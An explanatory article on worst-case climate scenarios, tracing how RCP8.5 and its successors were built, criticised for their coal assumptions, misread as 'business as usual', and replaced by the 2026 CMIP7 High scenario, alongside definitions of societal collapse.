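# Worst-case climate scenarios and predictions of societal collapse

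## What climate scenarios are, and what collapse means

A climate scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future might go under stated assumptions about population, economic growth, technology, land use and policy. Climate scientists need scenarios because warming over the coming century depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn and how much forest they clear, which nobody can calculate in advance. So researchers pick a handful of contrasting paths, work out what each would do to the climate, and compare the results. The paths with the highest emissions get most of the public attention, and newspapers, campaigners and politicians have often presented them as forecasts, sometimes of the end of civilisation. People use that phrase for outcomes ranging from the failure of one state to human extinction.

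### Scenario, projection and forecast

Suppose a woman has 12,000 euros in savings and assumes that she will spend 1,000 euros a month more than she earns. That assumption is a scenario. The resulting calculation, that her account will be empty after twelve months, is a projection. It is correct if she spends that way, but it doesn't show whether she will. A forecast has to take into account how she is likely to behave. Her brother knows that she always cuts back once the balance drops below 5,000 euros, so he puts the chance of an empty account within the year at one in twenty. If the projection frightens her into spending less, the money will last, but the projection will still have been correct for the spending it assumed.

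The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, makes the same distinctions. *Annex I* (2023), the glossary to its latest synthesis report, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on consistent assumptions, and says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The glossary to the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science describes a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario, so it depends on assumptions that may never come true. The same glossary describes a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate what will actually happen, starting from a particular state of the climate. Forecasts typically cover seasons, years or a decade, and usually give probabilities. A forecast for 2100 would also have to estimate the probability of different human choices, which a scenario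 assumes.

The World Bank notes in its climate glossary that a projection becomes a prediction as soon as someone calls it "most likely".

Scenarios carry no probabilities, but their designers do make a rough judgement of likelihood. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present the newest set and require every scenario in it to be plausible, meaning it has a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They call this judgement subjective and do not assign probabilities, because the available methods rest on choices that many of their colleagues do not share. They expect the highest and lowest pathways to be less likely than those in between, since they asked for emissions "as high as plausible" at one end and as low as plausible at the other.

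Writers have used "business as usual" for two different kinds of scenario. A baseline scenario assumes no climate policy, or none beyond a certain date, and is used to measure what policy achieves. A current-policy scenario assumes that policies already in force stay unchanged. The IPCC glossary associates the phrase with current policies and recent trends, and describes it as less common among researchers than it used to be. That shift seems wise, because each new climate law widens the gap between the two kinds of scenario, and a reader who mistakes a no-policy baseline for the world's current path can be badly wrong.

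### The modelling chain

Researchers reach a statement such as "warming will cause X extra deaths by 2100" in four steps, with largely separate groups working on each.

A climate scenario begins with a storyline. Modellers currently use five, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), whose titles include "sustainability", "regional rivalry" and "fossil-fuelled development". Each describes how population, incomes, technology and cooperation between countries might develop, and includes figures that researchers revise. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the 2024 update of the middle-of-the-road storyline puts the world's population in 2100 at 9.9 billion, a billion more than the 2013 version.

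An integrated assessment model, which is a computer model of the economy, energy and land use, then turns the storyline into emissions. It uses population, incomes and the prices of coal, gas and solar power to calculate what energy people use, how much land they farm, and how much carbon dioxide, methane and soot enters the air each year. Several teams run the same scenario through their own models, and the coordinators select one run per scenario as the "marker" that later studies will use. The seven markers of 2026 come from seven different models. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that many other storylines could lead to much the same emissions, so the one behind a given pathway is only an illustration. Doubts about that storyline therefore don't show that the emissions are implausible.

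Climate models estimate how much warming a scenario's emissions would cause. The most detailed, known as Earth system models, simulate the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and plant life. The amount of warming depends on how much carbon dioxide the land and sea absorb, and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Neither is known exactly, so a single scenario yields a range of temperatures. In earlier rounds, the coordinators gave every model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the ranges left out the uncertainty about absorption. In the current round, they ask modelling centres to calculate concentrations from emissions if their models can, which may widen the ranges. Detailed runs take so much computing time that centres can manage only a few scenarios, and researchers use much simpler models for the rest.

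Last, an impact model combines local heat, rainfall and humidity with data on population and wealth to estimate crop losses, flood damage or deaths from warming. Impact studies have to wait for the climate runs. In the previous round, according to Van Vuuren and colleagues, the steps from the emissions work to the final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and impact researchers then had to refine the output before they could begin. A study of climate harm from the early 2020s may therefore rest on what energy modellers thought reasonable in 2015.

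The coordinators ask the integrated assessment teams to leave out all damage from climate change, whether to farming, energy use, economic growth or ecosystems. Impact modellers will add this damage later, so including it earlier would count it twice, and the integrated assessment models lack the detail to represent it properly. As a result, even in the hottest scenario the economy develops as if the heat did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters most for the high pathways. Because of it, no pathway in the set can include a collapse caused by warming, and judging whether a society would survive a given scenario requires other evidence.

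### Why 8.5 is not a temperature

The Earth takes in energy as sunlight and loses it to space as heat. Extra greenhouse gases hold back some of that heat, so more energy arrives than leaves until the planet has warmed enough to restore the balance. Radiative forcing measures how much an outside driver, such as extra carbon dioxide, changes the net flow of energy, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, the highest pathway in the IPCC's fifth assessment, forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, about the power drawn by one household LED bulb for every square metre of the planet.

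McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that some readers mistake the 8.5 in RCP8.5 for degrees of warming. The IPCC's best estimate for the scenario was about half that, 4.3 °C above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C.

There have been four generations of scenarios since 2000:

| Scenarios | Published | IPCC assessment | What the names refer to | Highest member |
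|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | 2000 | Third (2001) and Fourth (2007) | Families of storylines, by letter and number | A1FI |
| RCPs | 2011 | Fifth (2013) | Forcing in 2100 | RCP8.5 |
| SSPs | 2017 | Sixth (2021) | Storyline, then forcing in 2100 | SSP5-8.5 |
| CMIP7 scenarios | 2026 | Seventh (in preparation) | Trend in emissions | High |

Researchers deliberately left social storylines out of the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) so that any level of forcing could be combined with different accounts of society. The SSPs supplied those accounts. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines the fifth storyline with forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. The 2026 set drops the numbers and uses names that run from Very Low to High. The new High scenario is well below the old top one, though warming under it could still pass 4 °C by 2100, according to the WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*.

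The scenarios come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP). In CMIP, modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that scientists can compare the results. A group within CMIP, ScenarioMIP, designs the scenarios. For the latest set, it held a first meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023, sent drafts to an advisory group of around 80 people, opened the proposal to public review, and published the design in April 2026.

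The IPCC assesses the results of these recent scenarios but does not own them. After news reports and social media posts credited it with the ScenarioMIP paper, it issued a statement in May 2026 explaining that it does no research of its own, runs no models, and did not own the scenarios in its previous assessment either. The confusion has some basis in history, because the earlier SRES scenarios came from the IPCC's own *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Since then the research community has developed the scenarios. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the IPCC's comments on the 2026 design counted like those of any other reviewer.

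### What counts as collapse

Writers on climate use "collapse" loosely, and two recent definitions differ. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a call for more research on the worst outcomes, defines societal collapse as significant political fragmentation or state failure, together with a relatively rapid and lasting loss of capital and of "systems identity" (roughly, whatever makes a society recognisably the same one). The paper adds that collapse can lead to many more deaths and much more illness.

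*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, by the philosophers Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's material and organisational capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. The loss must affect most of the population and be hard to reverse. The philosophers compare it with the collapse of a fishery, where fish stocks have shrunk so far that nobody can live off them any more. In both cases, something declines below the level at which it still works. Because the definition concerns capacity, it excludes failures due only to bad government. If better leaders could restore the food supply with the means at hand, the society has not collapsed.

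Kemp and colleagues define collapse as a large and lasting loss of political unity, capital and identity, while Steel and colleagues define it as a large and lasting loss of the capacity to meet basic needs. If a federation broke into three states and permanently lost much of its industry, but still fed, housed and policed its people, it could well count as a collapse under the first definition but could not under the second. The second definition is more useful for judging public warnings because it names things one can check, though it leaves open how steep the loss must be. Neither definition includes a particular number of deaths.

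Steel and colleagues separate three cases from the philosophical literature by how many societies collapse. In a *local collapse*, vulnerable states fail while richer ones stay stable and able to help. Low-lying atoll nations such as Kiribati and the Maldives are the usual examples. In a *broken world*, a phrase from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, many societies have collapsed and large areas are uninhabitable, but some big industrial societies carry on in poverty. Mulgan imagines them holding "survival lotteries" to decide who dies when food or water runs short. In a *global collapse*, even those industrial societies fail. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon gives an example in her picture of a world 5 °C warmer, where hungry people crowd towards a shrinking number of scattered habitable refuges.

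A separate scale is based on the number of deaths. Kemp and colleagues define global decimation risk as the probability of losing 10% or more of the world's population within years or decades, along with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food. For global catastrophic risk, the loss is 25%. With more than eight billion people alive, these thresholds mean over 800 million and over two billion deaths, respectively. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% as a loss with historical precedents and 25% as an unprecedented one, though they admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. Extinction risk is the probability that nobody is left. That is a far greater loss than a quarter of humanity, which would be the worst disaster ever recorded but would still leave some six billion people, about as many as were alive in 2000.

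An event can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. The complete collapse of a country of five million people can add little to the global death count, and many states could keep working even if a tenth of humanity died.

The adjectives also lack settled meanings. Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" by temperature, as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. They use "catastrophic climate change" for the potential for climate change to contribute plausibly and significantly to the loss of 25% of the world's population, so climate change need not be the sole cause. McSweeney and colleagues note that the United Nations has also called warming of 2.5 to 3 °C "catastrophic", without attaching such a death toll. "Existential", a word politicians often use, usually refers to a lasting loss of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that Kemp and colleagues find too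 ambiguous for research. A collapse message, meaning a public message that climate change will or may end civilisation or kill a large share of humanity, can use any of these senses, and the audience often cannot tell which.

The next sections follow the modelling chain, from how the highest pathways were built and came to be treated as forecasts to estimates of likely warming, deaths and lost output. Later sections cover the evidence on whether climate change could cause societies to collapse, the computer models of collapse, and the origins of the best-known claims about billions of deaths. The last sections cover how frightening messages affect people, how many people expect collapse, and how to state a worst case so that people understand it.

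## How a high-emission pathway is built, and why the top one was dropped

RCP8.5 is based on a scenario that researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published in 2007. That scenario updated one of the IPCC's storylines from 2000, about a divided world with a fast-growing population and slow economic development. The designers of the RCPs were then looking for pathways that climate modellers could use. They considered 324 published scenarios, of which 37, from seven teams, met their criteria. From these they chose four that together spanned the range of forcing in the literature, with the IIASA scenario as the highest. They wanted an even number so that none would look like the obvious middle choice.

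RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines published at the time, and about 40 published scenarios reached a similar forcing, so it was high but not an outlier. The percentile depends on which scenarios modellers chose to publish, so it doesn't measure how likely the world was to follow such a path.

### What went into RCP8.5

In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assume that the world's population reaches 12 billion in 2100. In their scenario, total output grows to about 250 trillion dollars a year at 2005 prices, which is middling for the literature, but output per person is only about 20,000 dollars, well below the median scenario. The income gap between rich and poor countries narrows only a little. Countries trade little energy or technology and rely on their own fuel deposits.

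Slow technical progress matters as much as population growth. Energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per dollar of output, falls by 0.5% a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Over a century, this cuts the energy needed per dollar by 39%, compared with 63% at 1% a year, so an economy of the same size needs about two-thirds more energy at the slower rate. Because population and output also grow, demand for primary energy (the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity or petrol) almost triples.

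IIASA's energy model, MESSAGE, calculates the cheapest way to meet that demand in 11 world regions, so the result depends heavily on the assumed cost of each technology. Riahi and colleagues assumed that each doubling of installed renewable capacity would lower costs by less than 10%. After ten doublings, a 10% reduction each time leaves the cost at 35% of its starting point, while a 20% reduction, roughly what solar panels have achieved in practice, leaves it at 11%. They were more optimistic about fossil fuel technologies, which they assumed would improve a good deal. In their scenario, easily reached oil becomes scarce, oil and gas prices roughly double by mid-century, and producers start turning coal into liquid fuel. Coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100.

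Annual greenhouse gas emissions triple over the century, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide from energy makes up about three-quarters of the increase. Much of the rest comes from feeding 12 billion people, since fertiliser releases nitrous oxide, and cattle and rice paddies release methane.

Some things go well in the RCP8.5 scenario. Governments enforce their air pollution laws, so sulphur emissions fall steeply, and nuclear power and biomass provide much of the electricity after 2050. Riahi and colleagues also ran the scenario with climate policy added. They found it technically possible to bring forcing down to 2.6 watts per square metre, the level of the lowest RCP, but this required avoiding 87% of the century's carbon dioxide emissions. RCP8.5 was the baseline for such comparisons. Its creators called it a "high-emission business as usual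 scenario", and that label shaped how later readers understood it.

SSP5-8.5, the successor, reaches the same forcing with an almost opposite society. Its storyline, the fifth, has only about seven billion people in 2100, all of them in a rich world. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, put energy use in that world at 250 gigajoules per person a year, which is 3.3 times the 2016 level and well outside historical experience. No other storyline led to 8.5 watts per square metre without climate policy.

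Doubts about one storyline don't normally discredit a pathway, but both storylines that lead to 8.5, one of a crowded, poor world and the other of a rich one, depend on an enormous expansion of coal. If that expansion is implausible, both storylines are doubtful.

### Why modellers run an extreme case

Two runs of one climate model with identical emissions will differ by chance, because the model generates its own weather. One run may have a warm decade and the other a wet one, and this natural variability can hide the effect of the emissions. Researchers can reduce it by averaging several runs, but the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of their number, so an effect half as large takes four times as many runs to detect. A strongly forced scenario produces a larger effect and so needs fewer runs, which matters because computing time is scarce. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask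 modelling centres for at least five runs per scenario, and suggest giving priority to the three lowest pathways, which are the hardest to tell apart.

A hot scenario also lets researchers study risks that would barely appear in a moderate one. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask what would happen if climate policy largely failed, and how far known ways of adapting would still work. They also ask about extreme weather at such temperatures and about tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet may continue by itself.

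A high-emission pathway can be useful even if it is unlikely. For some questions about physics, it doesn't even have to be plausible. An engineer may likewise load a model bridge until it breaks without expecting that much traffic on the real one. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage others to produce pathways above or below their range.

### The argument about coal

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, energy researchers at the University of British Columbia, argued in 2017 that climate research should stop giving priority to the 8.5 pathways. Their four-part argument challenged the coal supply assumed in the models and did not depend on climate policy or cheap solar power.

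Ritchie and Dowlatabadi began with the historical record. World coal use per person had stayed roughly level since the 1920s, and averaged 18 gigajoules a year from 1965. China's boom lifted it to 21. Yet of 200 baselines compiled for the IPCC's fifth assessment, 98% showed a long period of growth in coal use per person. In the median baseline, the world produced 500 exajoules of coal in 2100, compared with 150 in 2016. The researchers call this projected growth the "return to coal". They thought China's output had peaked in 2013, but it has since set new records. However, world coal use has not grown as the baselines assumed, and Hausfather says it has plateaued.

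They traced this break with history to a 1997 paper by the energy analyst Hans-Holger Rogner. Geologists distinguish reserves, the deposits that companies have explored and can extract profitably with today's technology, from resources, which include everything thought to be in the ground. Rogner pointed out that resources keep turning into reserves as extraction improves. He assumed that productivity would rise 1% a year, so fuel that costs $40 a barrel to extract would cost about $24 after 50 years. If that continued for long enough, nearly all the world's coal would become affordable to extract.

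The idea is sensible, but Ritchie and Dowlatabadi object to how Rogner and later modellers applied it. Where estimates of a deposit varied, Rogner took the highest plausible one. He also credited every deposit with all its future productivity gains at once, so coal in a model could in effect be mined in 2030 with the equipment of 2080. Nobody had tested the assumed rate of learning against records. When Ritchie and Dowlatabadi did so in separate work, the rate explained the running costs of oil and gas production fairly well but did not fit coal. Not all models applied future productivity gains early. IMAGE, for example, recalculates costs in each period from past extraction only.

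The third part of the argument is that an oil company gains little by proving the existence of oil it won't sell for 60 years, so the world's known oil reserves have stayed at around 30 to 50 years of production. Coal reserves, which surveyors assess by other methods, have stood at 100 to 900 years. When modellers use both figures to simulate a whole century, oil seems to run short halfway through, while coal seems almost endless.

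If the return to coal were a by-product of this difference, the shift from oil to coal should begin around when the known oil runs out. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that the shift in the 200 baselines began in 2030 for the median and 2050 for the higher and lower scenarios, as they had expected. The test is weak, because a real shortage of oil would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge in a footnote that the dates may mark a rise in oil costs, but say that the models' costs often follow the boundary between reserves and resources anyway.

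Better knowledge had also cut estimates of total coal reserves by two-thirds in two decades, according to *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, an earlier working paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi.

Last, they looked at earlier forecasts of the same kind. In the 1970s IIASA had used a forerunner of MESSAGE to project world energy use. In both of its scenarios, producers made liquid fuel from coal on a large scale from about 2000, and output reached 10 million barrels a day by 2030 in the low case and 30 million in the high one. By 2017, coal supplied much less than 1% of the world's liquid fuel. American studies from the same period were no more accurate. One, in a scenario meant to emphasise solar power, overestimated recent coal use per person in the United States by a factor of five.

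Ritchie and Dowlatabadi doubt that other fuels could replace the missing coal. RCP8.5 already relies on oil sands, shale and similar sources for the equivalent of 180 million barrels a day, on average, throughout the century, about twice the world's oil production in 2016. They conclude that the pathway is "exceptionally unlikely". They also argue that a well-known attempt to put probabilities on the RCPs gave too much weight to old coal estimates, some dating from 1913. Without these, they say, the upper limit for forcing in 2100 would be between 6 and 7 watts per square metre.

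### How the designers applied "as high as plausible"

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the CMIP7 scenarios, accepted much of this criticism. They cite Ritchie and Dowlatabadi among the critics of the old extremes and write that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They attribute this to the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

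For the new High scenario, Van Vuuren and colleagues asked how far emissions could still rise from the world of the mid-2020s. In their account, governments weaken or abandon climate policy and stop cooperating on the environment, while people take up technologies and habits that use a lot of energy. They suggest this could happen if residents object to wind farms, politicians want to protect fossil fuel jobs, or a shortage of materials stops the costs of solar panels, turbines and batteries from falling. They describe the scenario as a deep departure from current trends, and say it is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other six scenarios.

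The modelling teams tried several storylines about how societies might develop. Both the rich, fossil-fuelled storyline and "regional rivalry", in which nationalism and conflict push climate policy aside, produced high emissions. Emissions were reasonably similar in the two, though often slightly higher in the rich storyline. The coordinators chose regional rivalry because its societies would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying harm.

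Van Vuuren and colleagues also chose not to give the High pathway much air pollution. The second-highest pathway in the previous set, SSP3-7.0, included a lot of haze, which reflects sunlight and masks some of the warming. During the open review of their draft, they explained that impact researchers had asked for as much warming as was plausible, rather than just high carbon dioxide emissions.

One check on a scenario's plausibility is whether enough fuel exists. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite an estimate that burning all proved fossil fuel reserves would release about 2,870 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. High emits about 3,820 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, including emissions from land use. SSP5-8.5 would have emitted about 7,600 billion. So even the new scenario needs fuel that companies cannot extract profitably today. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider this acceptable because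 the total stays well below estimates of resources, which include fuel that better technology or higher prices might make profitable to extract. They cite Rogner's 1997 paper, which uses essentially the same reasoning.

The integrated assessment models leave out climate damage, so the designers' judgement that High is plausible assumes that warming does the economy no harm. In the open review, they acknowledged that criticism of this assumption "remains unaddressed". It isn't clear whether leaving out damage makes the projected emissions too high or too low. Damage could reduce emissions by shrinking the economy, but people might also burn more fuel for cooling and have less money to replace old power stations.

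The designers require a pathway to have more than a negligible likelihood, but they have not said what probability would count as negligible. They left other researchers to judge how likely each finished pathway is. They also accept that the real future may fall outside the range of their pathways.

### How far the top fell

The ScenarioMIP team released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. Hausfather ran the new pathways and their predecessors through 841 versions of the same simple climate model to represent the uncertainty in how the climate responds. Full results from the detailed Earth system models will take longer and may differ.

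| | SSP5-8.5 | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | Rich, fossil-fuelled | Regional rivalry | Middle of the road |
| Climate policy | None | Rolled back | Frozen as of 2025 |
| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | About 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | About 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.6 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 5–95% range | 3.5–6.2 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |

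The warming figures are relative to 1850–1900. Hausfather also gives 4.7 °C for SSP5-8.5 in another comparison, a difference too small to matter here.

The Medium scenario follows current policies and leaves out pledges not backed by law. The median warming estimates for High and Medium are 0.4 °C apart, while the range for each spans more than 1.5 °C. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world could end up hotter under Medium than the central estimate for High.

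In the same model, the highest scenarios of the three previous generations produced similar median warming, with 4.6 °C for the top SRES scenario, 4.9 °C for RCP8.5 and 4.6 °C for SSP5-8.5. RCP8.5 produces the most warming despite emitting less carbon dioxide than SSP5-8.5, because its 12 billion people and their farms release far more methane and nitrous oxide. The IPCC's older estimate of 4.3 °C for RCP8.5 is not directly comparable, because it is an average for 2081–2100 and came from an earlier generation of models.

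Part of the drop comes from a change in what the top scenario represents. SSP5-8.5 described a world that never adopted climate policy. The 2026 set has no such baseline, and High starts from a world in which decades of policy and investment have already changed the energy system. Repealing a solar subsidy won't make panels as expensive as they were in 2011. Hausfather points to cheap solar, wind and batteries, and to clean-energy investment of more than two trillion dollars a year. He argues that coal use would not rise to the levels in RCP8.5 even if governments rolled back their policies.

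Hausfather compares SSP5-8.5 with the current-policy path and attributes around 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap in warming to progress in cutting emissions. The remaining 1.0 °C or so arises because SSP5-8.5 was not a particularly likely baseline in the first place.

Hausfather doesn't show how he arrived at 0.7 °C, and any such figure depends on a guess about how much the world would have warmed without the progress. Adding 0.7 °C to the 2.9 °C for Medium implies about 3.6 °C, close to the 3.7 °C that SSP3-7.0 reaches in the same model. Someone who thinks the world was heading for 3.3 °C would credit progress with only 0.4 °C. The estimate is best treated as an informed approximation, but it suggests that climate action accounts for less than half of the 1.7 °C.

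### Whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible, and whether High is too high

Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the old emission levels "have become" implausible, which implies that they were once plausible, and there is a reasonable case for that. When Riahi and colleagues published RCP8.5 in 2011, China's coal output was nearing the end of a 2.8-fold rise from 1999 to 2013. Solar power was still expensive, and dozens of published scenarios reached a similar forcing.

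Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's argument suggests that the coal assumptions could have been questioned in 2011. They were as untested then as in 2017, and the projections of the 1970s were already known to have failed. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi also found that the models behind the main RCP and SSP scenarios all based their fuel supplies on Rogner's method. If so, the agreement among dozens of scenarios is much weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the modellers may have inherited the same error.

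Their evidence shows that nobody had tested the coal assumption, but it doesn't show that the coal could never be mined. American shale drillers have turned a great deal of supposedly uneconomic oil and gas into reserves. The record of past forecasts is also less one-sided than they suggest. By their own account, IIASA's low scenario from the 1970s closely anticipated the growth in total energy use, and its coal projection, after being too high for decades, was roughly right for a while once China's boom raised world production.

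On balance, RCP8.5 was defensible in 2011 as an outer limit, given what energy modellers then believed about coal, but much harder to defend as a description of what would happen without climate policy. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a path can be plausible enough for a stress test and still be very unlikely. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi go further and think even the stress test should have used a lower figure.

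The same dispute has begun over the new High scenario. In a February 2025 review of the draft, the climate scientist Jean-Francois Lamarque said it still seemed to contain something close to RCP8.5 and asked whether the designers had ignored the critics. He found the upward bend in High's emissions "hard to justify". Van Vuuren and colleagues replied in January 2026 that they had not ignored the criticism, and that preliminary estimates put the scenario's forcing below 7 watts per square metre.

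There are still reasons to think High is too high. It would require more fossil fuel than today's proved reserves contain, and the recent expansion of renewables would have to slow substantially. The version of High chosen for climate models comes from GCAM, one of the models whose fuel supply estimates Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced to Rogner. The version of GCAM they examined included enough unconventional oil at under $45 a barrel to last 900 years at the 2016 rate of use.

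However, High's emissions in 2100 are only about a third above today's, which is modest growth for 75 years. Global fossil fuel emissions were still rising when the designers finished their work, and Hausfather notes that the United States weakened its climate policies during both of Donald Trump's terms. High's forcing of just under 7 watts per square metre is also near the upper limit that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, two of the strongest critics of RCP8.5, suggested in 2017.

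## How RCP8.5 was read as a forecast, by its users and its opponents

Many researchers and journalists were treating RCP8.5 as the expected future years before the CMIP7 designers dropped the 8.5 pathways. People were already calling high scenarios "business as usual" before RCP8.5 existed.

### "Business as usual" from 1990 to 2014

The IPCC's first assessment report, published in 1990, included four scenarios and named the highest one "Business-as-Usual". This scenario assumed that the world would get much of its energy from coal, improve efficiency only modestly and go on clearing tropical forests until none were left. The summary for policymakers introduced the resulting warming, about 0.3 °C per decade, with the words "we predict". The scenario's name and the verb "predict" made a result that depended on these assumptions sound like a forecast of what would happen by default.

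The SRES scenarios of 2000 had no default baseline. All of them assumed no climate policy, and the IPCC attached no likelihood to any. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic*, puts most of them between about 25 and 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, a wide range of outcomes for a world without climate policy.

In 2006 the IPCC asked for new scenarios that would cover the full range in the literature, and in September 2007 its scenario group met in the Netherlands to choose them. In the baselines the group considered, which assumed no climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from about 20 to 100 billion tonnes a year, with a median a little under 60. The scenario that became RCP8.5 was near the top of that range, and the one that became RCP4.5 was near the bottom. In *The Real Costs of Implausible Scenarios*, Pielke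 points out that a table in the 2011 overview of the RCPs by van Vuuren and others lists RCP4.5 as a "very low baseline" and RCP6.0 as a "medium baseline". On this reading, three of the four pathways could represent a world without climate policy.

By the fifth assessment, in 2013 and 2014, only RCP8.5 could be read as a future without climate policy. The IPCC now presented RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as the results of policy, and its baselines ran from about 50 to 105 billion tonnes, with the lower ones gone. Pielke calls this the IPCC's most consequential error. He thinks it was a mistake rather than a tactic. He says he doesn't know how it happened, but he suspects the criteria for admitting scenarios to the IPCC's database.

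His account is useful but slightly oversimplified. The same 2011 overview also describes RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as "medium stabilization scenarios", and the model runs chosen to represent them included climate policy, even though other teams had reached similar forcing without any. The ambiguity therefore predates the fifth assessment. The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report placed the no-policy baselines between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, which makes RCP8.5 the upper edge of that range rather than the typical outcome. But an impact researcher who wanted climate model output for a world without climate policy could download only one pathway, RCP8.5.

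In their 2011 paper, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "high-emission business as usual scenario". Later users tended to drop "high-emission". Van Vuuren, who was not an author of that paper, now says that "business as usual" was "always a wrong way to describe it", according to Pielke, and told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". He may well be right about the likelihood, but his account is generous to the scenario builders, because users who called RCP8.5 business as usual were repeating what its creators had written.

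### Into abstracts, national assessments and planning

An impact study usually compares two pathways, because the gap between them suggests what climate policy could achieve. Researchers often treated RCP8.5 as the world without policy and RCP4.5 or RCP2.6 as the world with it. Suppose a study finds 100 extra heat deaths a year in some city under RCP8.5 and 40 under RCP4.5. If RCP8.5 is business as usual, policy saves 60 lives a year. But if the city would have had 70 extra deaths without policy, policy saves only 30. The study would then overstate the benefit by a factor of two, even if it calculated the deaths under each pathway correctly.

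The "business-as-usual" label also made conditional dates look like forecasts. *The projected timing of climate departure from recent variability* (Mora et al., 2013) estimated when temperatures in the average place would leave the range they had stayed within since 1860. Its abstract gives 2069 for a stabilisation scenario and 2047 for a "business-as-usual" one, without identifying them as RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. The *New York Times* put 2047 in its headline, and its readers had no way to know that the year depended on the highest of four pathways.

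National assessments made similar choices. The fourth US National Climate Assessment, completed in 2018, relied mainly on RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, which it labelled "lower" and "higher". The labels are accurate, but a planner who looks up a county's future rainfall and finds only two columns, with no indication of which is more likely, may reasonably take the higher one as what happens if nobody acts. The fifth assessment, in 2023, used a wider set of scenarios.

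Local planners then used such figures. Pielke traces some land-use decisions on the New Zealand coast to the reading of RCP8.5 as a baseline. A commenter on one of his posts describes a talk about which trees to plant in Californian cities. The speaker had reportedly used RCP8.5 to predict local temperatures and, when questioned, defended it as what would happen without change. This is one person's recollection, but it shows the mistake clearly. A city that plants only for the hottest pathway may choose trees that do badly in the climate it gets.

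Pielke writes that "tens of thousands" of papers use RCP8.5 as a baseline and have no practical value today. He gives no method for the count, and his dismissal of their value is too sweeping. A paper on what happens to a river basin at 3 °C of warming is still informative, whichever emissions pathway the model used to reach that temperature. Papers most need correction when their main result is a date or a difference between two pathways, because both depend directly on how fast emissions rise.

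### The argument of 2020

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had disputed RCP8.5's coal assumptions in 2017, but the dispute reached a wide scientific audience only in January 2020, when *Nature* published *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, a comment by Hausfather and Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the CICERO research centre in Oslo. They asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wrote that reaching RCP8.5 would take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, an amount larger than some estimates of recoverable coal. They put the warming under current policies at about 3 °C. They also worried that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme outcomes could make the problem look harder to solve than it is, and so encourage defeatism.

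Hausfather and Peters objected to labelling RCP8.5 "business as usual". They accepted that the pathway was useful for studying extreme risks, and that carbon-cycle feedbacks might produce high concentrations even from lower emissions.

The best-known defence, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, came in August of that year from Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, then at the Woods Hole Research Center in Massachusetts. They compared total human carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020, including those from clearing land, with the four RCPs. RCP8.5 came within 1% of that total. They also argued that it remained the best match until the middle of the century under current and stated policies, and concluded that it was a good tool for judging physical risk over the next few decades, the period most planners care about.

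Using cumulative totals is sensible, since warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total emitted. But RCP8.5's match to emissions through 2020 is weak evidence that the world will follow it, because the RCPs had barely begun to separate by then. The second-best fit in the same comparison was RCP2.6, the lowest pathway, which was about 7% too low. At around 40 billion tonnes a year, the world emitted roughly 600 billion tonnes over those years, whereas SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, includes about 7,600 billion tonnes after 2023.

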